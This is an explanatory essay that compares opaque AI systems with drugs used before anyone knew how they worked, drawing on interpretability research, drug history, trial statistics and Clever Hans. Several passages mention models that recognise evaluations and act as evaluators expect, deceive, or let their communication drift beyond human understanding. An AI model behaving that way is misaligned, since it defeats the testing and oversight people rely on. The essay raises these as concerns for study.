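# Is it a double standard to demand mechanistic understanding of AI but not of biological systems?

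## What is being asked for, and what it is compared with

People who work on the philosophy and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much anyone must know about the inside of an AI system before people rely on it. They often compare AI with medicine. Doctors prescribe some drugs, such as lithium, without a settled account of how they work, because trials showed that patients did better on them. For most purposes, doctors, regulators and patients accept that as enough. People can be warier of an AI system that helps to diagnose the same patients. *Is accuracy enough?*, a 2026 paper on AI in clinical neurophysiology (the branch of medicine that reads the electrical activity of the brain and nerves), reports that patients worry hospital staff may not understand how the software works, and counts "black box" systems as a clear barrier to trust. Some critics would keep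 such a system out of the clinic until somebody could explain it, however well it had performed in tests.

A system is opaque when people can observe its inputs and outputs but don't understand how it gets from one to the other. The drug and the diagnostic program are both opaque in this sense. The case for using either rests on behavioural validation, which means trusting a system on the basis of its tested performance, such as trials and track records, without knowing its mechanism. The dispute is over whether behavioural validation can be enough for the drug but not for the program.

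### How people build a network without knowing how it works

Not all AI is opaque. Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled in Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI* that when he was a graduate student, researchers understood more or less everything about what they were building. They worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams of probabilities in which every node and arrow has a clear meaning. The opacity came with deep neural networks, the technology behind today's language models.

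A neural network is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total (a common rule turns any negative total into zero). The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly the units affect one another. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

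Training is a matter of repeated small corrections. Take a single unit with inputs of 0.5 and 1.0 and weights of 0.8 and −0.3. Its activation is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.1. Suppose the right answer for this example is 0.5. The squared error *E* is then (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight *w* so that the error shrinks:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*E*/∂*w*)

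Here *η* is a small step size that the developers choose. With *η* = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and −0.22, and the activation rises to 0.2, which is closer to the target. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers run it on all the weights together, billions of them in a large model, over a vast number of examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and the target is the next word or word fragment.

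Anyone with a pencil can check that arithmetic, but doing so doesn't show what the unit is for. The developers chose the layout, the data and the measure of error, but not the weights or what the weights would jointly compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that no human ever wrote a blueprint for how the network should do its task. They also stress how odd the resulting ignorance is, since researchers have every weight to full precision, can repeat any computation exactly and can interfere with it at any point, yet still cannot say how the network as a whole works.

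They lack a mechanistic explanation, an account of how a system's parts and their interactions produce what it does. The standard definition of a mechanism comes from a 2000 paper by the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) presents a mechanism as entities and activities organised to carry a process from set-up conditions to termination conditions. The entities are parts with properties such as location and structure, and the activities are what those parts do to bring about change. Rabiza applies this to an image-classifying network. The set-up is an image entering a network with its weights in place, the activities are the successive transformations of that image from layer to layer, and the process ends in a score for each possible label.

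The description so far fits any such network, but a real explanation has to identify what particular parts contribute. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example. Researchers studying a vision model found a unit that detects cars. It draws on units that detect wheels, checks for wheels below the body of the car, and combines that with other visual signals. The parts have roles, and their arrangement explains why the answer is "car". In language models, Amodei adds, the vast majority of single units turned out to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The search for explanations like that of the car detector is called mechanistic interpretability.

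*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws two lessons from the older literature on mechanisms that matter for any comparison with biology. The first is that explaining a mechanism is valuable largely because it supports intervention, since someone who knows what each part does knows which part to change to get a different result. The second is that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger process, or may explain the firing itself by the ion channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other. Saying that somebody "understands the mechanism" of a brain or a network is therefore incomplete without specifying the level and the purpose, and nothing, including a drug, could ever meet a demand for understanding that leaves those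 out.

### Three demands under one name

People who say that AI should be understandable may be asking for quite different things.

Someone who has been refused a mortgage wants to know what in the application led to the refusal, and perhaps what would have changed the decision. Amodei notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which prevents opaque models from being used for them at all. A map of a neural network's units would not help the applicant much. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (2024) points out that technical explanations may take considerable expertise to follow, so an explanation has to suit the audience that needs it. Explainable AI, as that paper describes it, tries to make the system's behaviour easier for users to follow and does not try to look inside the black box.

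An assessor, such as a safety team or a regulator, wants an account of the system's internal workings because the assessor has to judge what the system might do next as well as what it did last time. Amodei hopes that models will eventually have a "brain scan", a check-up highly likely to find problems such as a tendency to deceive or a vulnerability to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model past its safeguards). Mechanistic interpretability serves this demand, and Williams and colleagues class it with explanations meant for theorists rather than lay audiences. An assessor also needs access to information about the system. Holz complains in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that much of the information needed to understand the most advanced systems remains inside the companies that build them.

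A scientist may instead want to know what causes in the world make the system's outputs correct. Amodei writes that models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that the patterns they predict are often hard for people to understand and bring no biological insight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this question from their own aim, which is to explain the network rather than its result in, say, a medical diagnosis.

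The drug comparison tends to blur these last two demands. A drug's mechanism is what the molecule does in the body to make the patient better, so understanding the inside of the system and understanding the causes of the good result are the same thing. A diagnostic network involves two separate mechanisms, one in the computer and one in the patient. Somebody could trace every step by which the network labels a scan without learning anything about why tumours grow, and a pathologist could know all about the tumour without knowing how the network works. The comparison is even less useful for the refused applicant, because patients do not expect a tablet to give reasons. The natural comparison for a mortgage model is the loan officer who used to make the decision.

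### Who makes the demand, and how strongly

Amodei's essay is probably the best-known statement of the case for understanding AI from the inside. He calls the present ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He expected very powerful systems as early as 2026 or 2027, and writes that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". His proposals are much milder than the condition of deployment this seems to imply. He wants more research, rules that make companies disclose how they test their models, and export controls on chips to China that might give researchers more time. He says governments should not yet mandate interpretability tests, because nobody knows what such a law should require.

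Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei would "bet strongly" on a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years of writing. On his own dates, the powerful systems could easily arrive before the tool. He expects some form of scan to become a key part of how developers test and release their most capable models, which is the closest he comes to making understanding a condition of release. Not being "totally ignorant" is also a weak requirement, which partial results like the car detector might already meet. He is describing a goal with an urgent deadline, and his company sells the systems in question. He also hopes that interpretability will give it a commercial advantage.

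In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that without sustained effort people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they ask for enough insight to keep oversight meaningful, not an understanding of every parameter, and say that even partial understanding helps if it catches risks early.

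They worry mostly about where AI development is heading. One concern, which they call operational opacity, is that as AI systems take a larger part in designing other AI systems, the results stay visible but the mechanisms get harder to explain. The other, interactional opacity, is that as AI agents talk more among themselves, their exchanges may drift away from language that people can follow. They propose that systems that help to develop themselves should also produce explanations for humans to examine, and that researchers should encourage agents to communicate in ways people understand. The passages that Pettersen and TechRadar report do not make understanding a condition of deployment.

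Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did much to start mechanistic interpretability, has made a firmer version of the demand. *Comprehension Decay*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his remark to the *New Yorker* in February 2026 that it is "crazy to use these models in high-stakes situations and not understand them". Taken literally, this makes understanding a condition of using the models, but only when the stakes are high. The mortgage applicant's demand for reasons already has legal force, and mechanistic interpretability does little to meet it.

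Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that nobody truly understands how language models work and hopes that interpretability will succeed. But he denies that the situation is new. He points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they knew how, and that the effort to find out gave rise to thermodynamics.

The history supports him up to a point. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines in the 1710s, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. But Newcomen could have pointed to the cylinder, the piston and the valves and said what each was for, because he had put them there for that purpose. By Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, this is already a good part of a mechanistic explanation. He lacked only the underlying theory of heat. A neural network's builders know the underlying arithmetic but lack an account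 of what the parts are for. So although the steam engine is a sound precedent for using a machine before anyone has the theory, it is a poor one for using a machine whose makers cannot explain its parts.

There are better precedents outside engineering. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes, evolution and the development of the brain among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. His colleague Emmanuel Ameisen offers a rival analogy, which *Comprehension Decay* repeats, that the present course is like understanding flight as well as the Wright brothers did and then going straight to a 747. Ameisen's objection is to the size of the jump, which is compatible with everything Ball says about steam.

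### What a difference in kind could be

A second reply, unlike Ball's historical one, appeals to consistency. Human decision-makers are opaque too, since no judge or doctor can trace how their brain reached a decision. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so demanding more transparency of AI is an unjustified double standard.

Defenders of a stricter demand can grant that brains and drugs are opaque and still resist the conclusion. They claim that artificial opacity differs from biological opacity in kind, not only in degree, and that this difference justifies asking more of AI. Amodei supports this claim less clearly than he may seem to. He writes that AI is opaque in a way that "fundamentally differs", but he is comparing it with ordinary software. He likens developing AI to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because developers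 set the conditions for growth but cannot predict the exact structure that results. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) goes further and proposes a single science for artificial and biological networks. Anyone who claims a difference in kind has to say in what respect the two differ, and there are at least three candidates.

One difference is how far the inside can be inspected, and here the network is plainly more open than the organism. Ball speaks of "perfect information" about what goes on inside a network, which no biologist has about an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher's position to that of a biologist who knew the precise reactions in every cell of the body. One could conclude that it is perverse to demand more explanation from the system that is easier to inspect, or equally that people ask more of AI because more is possible and would ask it of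 brains if they could. Holz's complaint qualifies both conclusions, because a network that its owner can inspect may be closed to everybody else.

Another possible difference is what the unseen process might do outside the tested conditions. Behavioural validation works only if later cases resemble the tests. Drug trials can also fail here, for instance when a side effect is too rare to appear in the trial. But a tablet does not act differently because it is in a trial. Horvitz and West worry, TechRadar reports, that models increasingly able to recognise an evaluation could give the responses evaluators expect. Amodei likewise thinks outward behaviour is an unreliable guide to deceit, and compares testing for it to asking people whether they are terrorists. People can also change their behaviour for an examiner, so this difference separates AI from drugs much more clearly than from people.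 To separate AI from people, one would have to add that long experience of other humans helps us guess what they will do in new circumstances but is a poor guide to what a network will do.

The remaining candidate is that people make AI systems and can change them. Developers choose to build neural networks, can retrain them, and can decline to release them, whereas nobody designed the human brain or can withdraw it to correct a fault. Amodei appeals to this when he writes that "we deserve to understand our own creations", and Horvitz's memory of Bayesian networks strengthens the point somewhat, since builders have at times worked with designs they did understand. But making a system does not make it less opaque. To get from "we made it" to "we must understand it before we use it", we need a moral premise about what makers owe to the people their products affect, and that premise would apply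 to other makers too. Drug companies are an awkward case for it, because a company chooses the molecule and can alter it or withdraw it from sale, but nobody designed the body in which the molecule acts.

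## Drugs used before anyone knew how they worked

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the best-known version of the drug comparison in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one. London came up repeatedly on the side that puts tested accuracy first, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the other. Floridi wants to add explicability to the traditional principles of medical ethics.

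London starts from the reasonable expectation that experts can explain why their advice is right. A structural engineer, for example, knows what loads a bridge will carry and what its steel will bear, and she can defend each choice by citing the causes at work. A deep network gives a doctor no such explanation. It is opaque, it contains no theory of disease, and the associations it picks up from past cases may not reflect causes.

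London replies that the engineer is a poor model for medicine. Engineers can explain so much about a bridge because they know nearly all the causes that affect it, while doctors know only some of the causes that affect the body, and their theories often turn out to be wrong. Companies had reasons to expect each drug they developed to work, but London cites figures showing that from 2006 to 2015, roughly nine in ten drugs that entered development were never approved for any use, and half of those that reached the last stage of trials failed there.

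A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing how. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so if the treated group does better by more than luck would account for, the treatment is probably the cause. London concludes that medical findings are often more secure than the theories offered to explain them, and that doctors should go by the findings. The same reasoning then applies to software. If an opaque program catches more true cases and raises fewer false alarms than one people can follow, a hospital that insists on the second program accepts more missed diagnoses in return for an explanation that may well be wrong.

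He attaches a condition to this. Regulators should clear each system only for the particular tasks on which somebody has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and should require trials against existing care and regular audits afterwards. (His answer to the best-known case against opaque models, a network that rated asthma patients as low-risk in pneumonia, relies on the same restriction.)

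The failure rates show that a theory is a poor guarantee that a drug will work, which is a little less than London wants them to prove. A theory may still be a good guide, since a company has to pick a few candidates out of thousands of compounds and might do far worse by picking blindly. London can accept this as long as the trial results settle whether the drug works.

### Aspirin, lithium and ether

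Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made the first pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid on 10 August 1897, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. Bayer's research director found that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation in animals, and the company began selling it as Aspirin in 1899. According to *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's use in pregnancy, the first real explanation came 72 years later, in 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin suppresses the production of prostaglandins, which promote pain, fever and swelling.

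The explanation proved most useful for a different illness, heart attack. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts that in the late 1960s, doctors who measured bleeding times rated aspirin a weak drug against clotting. In the mid-1970s Philip Majerus and his collaborators found that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, need to make a clumping signal. Platelets have no nucleus and cannot replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to keep them disabled. A large trial called ISIS-2 then established the benefit in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. In 1988 its investigators reported that 9.4% of those on aspirin had died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 11.8% of those on placebo.

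The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports that Pierce and colleagues consider accuracy enough to justify treating today's patient. They think the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it may help later patients. Aspirin fits this view, since in 1950 Bayer's ignorance of how it worked made no difference to people with headaches but arguably harmed people with heart attacks.

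Lithium is an even better example for London, because the theory that led to it was false. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that mental illness came from a poison in patients' urine. According to *Is There Justification to Treat Neurodegenerative Disorders by Repurposing Drugs?*, he injected guinea pigs with lithium urate because it is soluble, noticed that it sedated them, and then gave lithium carbonate to patients. All ten patients with mania improved, but those with schizophrenia or depression did not.

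Ten patients without a comparison group are weak evidence, and lithium was dangerous. Cade published in 1949, and his first patient died of lithium poisoning the next year. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou and his group later produced better evidence, and blood tests let doctors keep each patient's lithium level within a narrow safe range. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for long-term use in bipolar disorder in 1974.

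Lithium remains the first choice for preventing relapses in bipolar disorder, according to *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, a 2025 review, and researchers still have no full account of how it works. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* describes a 1980s experiment that suggested one possible mechanism: lithium completely blocked one chemical response to adrenaline in patients. But if lithium worked mainly this way, chemists should have been able to make a useful drug that targets the same pathway more precisely, and they haven't. A rival theory, that lithium depletes a substance called inositol in overactive nerve cells, dominated research for two decades.

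General anaesthesia is older than either. William Morton demonstrated ether in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the less of it a patient needs, which suggested that these drugs act by disturbing the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But *Inhaled Anesthetics* points out that the correlation is only approximate, and that some fat-soluble substances don't anaesthetise anyone. Researchers now look to proteins in the membrane. *Serotonin and beyond* reports that they have found a main target for the injected drugs propofol and etomidate, but the targets of inhaled anaesthetics are less clear. In *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* (2010), Garcia, Kolesky and Jenkins thought it odd that anaesthetists were still working without a precise understanding of their drugs. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*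 (2025) still leaves open which molecular targets matter most.

Anaesthetists rely on a dose defined by its effect instead of on a mechanism. They measure a vapour's strength by the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon makes a cut. They also stay in the room, watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and can turn the vapour down at any moment.

### What American labels must disclose

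US rules require drug companies to disclose when a drug's mechanism is unknown. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the label of a newer prescription drug has a subsection, 12.1, for the mechanism of action. If nobody knows the mechanism, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information". *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), has an equivalent rule for older drugs, and 12.1 was still a standard heading in the eCFR text of June 2026. Lithium's label lists the mechanism as unknown under that heading.

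Unless the FDA grants a waiver, a company may list an illness as a use of an ordinary drug only if adequate and well-controlled studies support that use, so it can't simply admit that it lacks evidence of benefit. The rules also make it far easier for a mechanism to count against a drug than in its favour. For most drugs, the company needs a waiver even to mention laboratory or animal results in the label's pharmacology section unless clinical studies have shown that they matter to patients. But if a drug has a well-understood mechanism that might harm a fetus, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to explain it.

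*Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) puts the share of approved drugs with no known primary target at 7%, and the share without a well-defined mechanism at up to 18%. These figures are old, and they depend on how deep an explanation has to go, since a chemist may know which protein a drug binds without knowing why that relieves depression. Still, they suggest that drugs like lithium are a minority. Researchers can explain at least the first steps of how most drugs work, so medicine is a weaker precedent for relying on fully opaque systems than London's examples imply.

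### When doctors trusted the theory

From the 1880s the American surgeon William Halsted treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles under it and the nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that a tumour spreads outward in an orderly way and that cutting more widely would leave less behind. Surgeons followed him for most of a century. In 1971 Bernard Fisher and colleagues began a trial that included 1,079 women with no sign of cancer in the nodes, who were assigned to the radical operation or to removal of the breast alone, with or without radiation. After 25 years, survival did not differ significantly between these groups.

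Beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, seemed likely to neutralize molecules that damage DNA, and people who ate more of it had less lung cancer. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, investigators gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers either a placebo or beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A. They stopped in January 1996, 21 months early, because the group taking the vitamins had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths. The theory was only partly responsible for the mistake, since the dietary surveys had also suggested that beta-carotene would help.

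People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats they suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

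Doctors were right that these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but they mistakenly assumed that this would mean fewer deaths. A researcher who finds a suspicious component in a neural network, suppresses it and watches its activation fall to zero has learned about as much as those doctors had. The case is also a problem for behavioural validation, because both drugs had passed a performance test before the FDA approved them in the mid-1980s. That test measured irregular beats rather than deaths.

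One of London's examples has weakened since he wrote. He cited the repeated failure of drugs that attack amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, as a sign that the theory behind them might be false. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, has since slowed decline by 27% relative to placebo over 18 months, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. The benefit is small, about half a point on an 18-point scale, but it is more than we would expect if the theory were false.

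### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the obvious case for the other side. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects before the company withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and never approved it.

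An explanation took another half-century. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, part of the machinery by which cells mark proteins for destruction. In 2018 two groups showed that the drug makes this machinery target a protein called SALL4. Supporting this finding, people who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have very similar limb defects. The discovery also explained why rodents had been so unreliable for predicting the drug's effects in humans, since small differences between the human and mouse versions of these proteins protect SALL4 in mice. It also explained why the drug works against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, because the same machinery destroys two other proteins that the cancer cells need.

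The mechanism explained a great deal, but it was discovered far too late to protect anyone. A rule against selling drugs without knowing their mechanisms would have kept thalidomide off the market in 1957. It would also have banned aspirin until 1971, and lithium to this day. A narrower rule, requiring companies to test a drug in several species of pregnant animal before pregnant women take it, would have had a good chance of catching the danger. Researchers found in 1962 that rabbits, unlike mice, were sensitive to thalidomide. Congress responded to the disaster that year by requiring well-controlled studies of effectiveness, but it did not require companies to know a drug's mechanism. In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, still without knowing how it harmed a fetus, under strict controls to prevent exposure during pregnancy.

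### What approval relies on, and what 3,000 good results can prove

A company usually tests a drug on animals first, then gives low doses to a few dozen people and raises the dose step by step. Trials in a few hundred patients follow, and then larger ones, typically with 300 to 3,000. The regulator approves the drug for a stated illness at a stated dose. After approval, doctors and companies report suspected reactions, and the regulator can add a warning or seek the drug's withdrawal.

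Drug warnings do not have to wait for an explanation of the harm. According to the eCFR, a company must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence linking a drug to a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved that the drug is the cause. In the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Aspirin had been in use for about eighty years by then, and its mechanism had been published a decade earlier, but neither had revealed the danger. After public warnings, reported US cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987, although how aspirin might trigger the syndrome is still unsettled.

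Rare harms get through trials for a simple arithmetical reason. Let *p* be the chance of failure in any one case. The chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual level of confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 cases pass without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 cases are too few to show that. Halothane, an anaesthetic that came into use in 1956, destroyed the patient's liver in roughly one in 6,000 to one in 35,000 operations. At a rate of one in 10,000, there is a 74% chance of a trial with 3,000 patients having no cases.

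For an AI system used ten million times a day, a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000 allows up to 10,000 failures daily. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million cases without a failure. The same calculation applies to a popular drug, but a drug usually reaches its patients over years, as reports of problems come in, while a developer can give a new model to all its users in an afternoon.

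Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the test cases are independent and drawn from the same population as the later ones, and if somebody notices a failure when it happens. If the patients or the questions change, the limit no longer applies to them.

### Carrying a result to new patients

At this point mechanisms become useful again, and some philosophers think they were necessary all along. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine requires evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and that some mechanism connects them. People now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis.

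A trial reported in 2001 shows the appeal of the thesis. The Israeli physician Leonard Leibovici randomised the records of 3,393 patients with blood infections and had somebody pray for one group, four to ten years after the patients had been in hospital. He reported that the group prayed for had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays. Hardly anybody took this as proof that prayer works backwards in time, because no known process could produce the effect. Aspirin before 1971 looks like a counterexample to the thesis only if "mechanism" means a complete account of how a drug works. Doctors then knew that a swallowed chemical reaches the blood and can act on tissue, which may be enough to satisfy the thesis.

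The thesis matters most when a doctor has to decide whether a trial result applies to a patient unlike those in the trial. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a drug to be approved for children based on adult trials plus supporting data, such as studies of how children's bodies absorb and clear it. If the kidneys remove much of a drug, the label must warn that older patients, whose kidneys often work less well, may be at greater risk. Nobody can say how lithium steadies mood, but a doctor who knows that it leaves the body through the kidneys has a good reason to give a 75-year-old less of it.

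Doctors in the 1950s did not know that premature babies' livers could not yet break down the antibiotic chloramphenicol. They gave the babies the same dose per kilogram that adults tolerated, and many of the babies turned grey and died. In both examples, the useful knowledge is partial, and it is more about how patients differ than about how the drug cures them.

### How far the comparison reaches

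Berman Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, made a related point against London in 2023. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know what it does in the brain, he argued, but she knows why she is prescribing it: her patient has unstable moods, and lithium had a certain rate of success in trials on people of a certain age and background. If her patient belonged to a group that the trials had barely included, she could hold back. She can't do this when an opaque program recommends a treatment, because she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan would still allow such programs where the doctor can confirm the advice independently, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestion, or where the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

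Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can make the same check with a program, by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. Chan had anticipated a reply like this, and argues that she might learn those people's ages without learning whether the program gives any weight to age. But a lithium trial doesn't reveal what part age plays in how the drug works either. It shows how well people of a given age did, and a trial of the program could show that too if the investigators reported results by age group. Chan's argument is stronger when a program recommends a treatment that nobody has tried for the patient's illness. London would not allow that use either, because nobody has validated it.

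Another objection in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that drug results hold up better in new settings than software results do. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in poor lighting at a Thai hospital. They reply that the problem was the program's quality and training data, which open development practices would reveal, and that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. This seems right as far as it goes, but the hospital still needed to know that the program depended on well-lit photographs. That is partial knowledge, like knowing that lithium leaves the body through the kidneys. The hospital was also lucky that the program rejected the photographs, since misreading them would have done more harm.

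Each of these programs has one job, whereas Amodei and Olah are mostly worried about general-purpose language models, for which London's condition is much harder to meet. A drug is a fixed molecule, and the bodies it enters differ but share most of their physiology, so a few thousand patients can represent millions reasonably well. The investigators also choose the dose, the illness and the outcome in advance. A general-purpose model has no single dose, illness or outcome to test. The same person may ask it to check a contract, interpret a rash and write software within an hour, and what counts as a failure is different each time. A trial of 3,000 requests therefore can't represent the model's uses as well as a drug trial represents patients.

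In practice, doctors already tolerate a good deal of untested use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of US prescriptions for common drugs were for uses the FDA had not approved, and that about three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. But a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug to each patient, and the toxicologists' findings about safe doses still apply.

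The rule of three is also less reassuring for a model than for a drug, because a model's failures need not be independent. Rare drug reactions occur in scattered people who happen to be vulnerable, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy, and anyone who finds an input that triggers it can share that input. A failure that never appeared in 3,000 tests may therefore appear thousands of times the next day. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even 30 million tests without a failure would not establish the limit that the formula gives.

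## Right answers for the wrong reason in a horse and a pneumonia model

Tests can also mislead when a system gets the right answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them in the tests but may be missing later. The usual example is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and he seemed able to add fractions, tell the time, spell words from a numbered table of letters and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

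*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes why so many people believed in the horse's abilities. His owner, von Osten, charged no fee, Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, and a group of thirteen men that included a circus manager looked for tricks and found none. However, Hans tended to fail when the questioner didn't know the answer. His admirers said this was because he could sense the person's ignorance and lost respect for them.

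### How Pfungst found the cue

Pfungst, who worked at Berlin's Psychological Institute, designed his experiments around that fact. He mixed questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, so that nobody could blame a bad result on the horse being tired. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans had heard both.

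| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans could not read or add, so he had to be getting the answers from the people around him. Pfungst planned to rule out the senses one at a time, starting with sight, so he fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he certainly couldn't.

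An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily this test could have gone wrong. In 39 of those 108 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans got 72% of them right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing. If Pfungst had done the same and added them to the 25 trials in which Hans hadn't seen the questioner, Hans's success rate without sight would have appeared to be about 53%, and the investigation might have moved on to his hearing.

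Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up very slightly and he stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this.

Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Hans also began to tap when Pfungst leaned forward without asking anything. Hans responded reliably at distances of up to three and a half metres, but got nothing right beyond four and a half.

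Pfungst did all this without dissecting the horse. He never learned how Hans's eye and brain could pick up movements that a circus manager had missed, and he didn't need to, because the questioner was doing the arithmetic. He had a very good account of what Hans was responding to, but no mechanistic explanation of Hans. He could reach that account because he had a specific alternative to test and only a few senses to check. Above all, he could separate the right answer from the false cue whenever he liked, by choosing a questioner who didn't know the answer.

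### A rule about asthma

Researchers testing a medical model often can't separate the two so easily. In the mid-1990s an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

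Neural networks did best. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. On another set they led by about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

The reason came from a different model, which was less accurate than the networks but produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma patients with pneumonia to be in serious danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely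 to die than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

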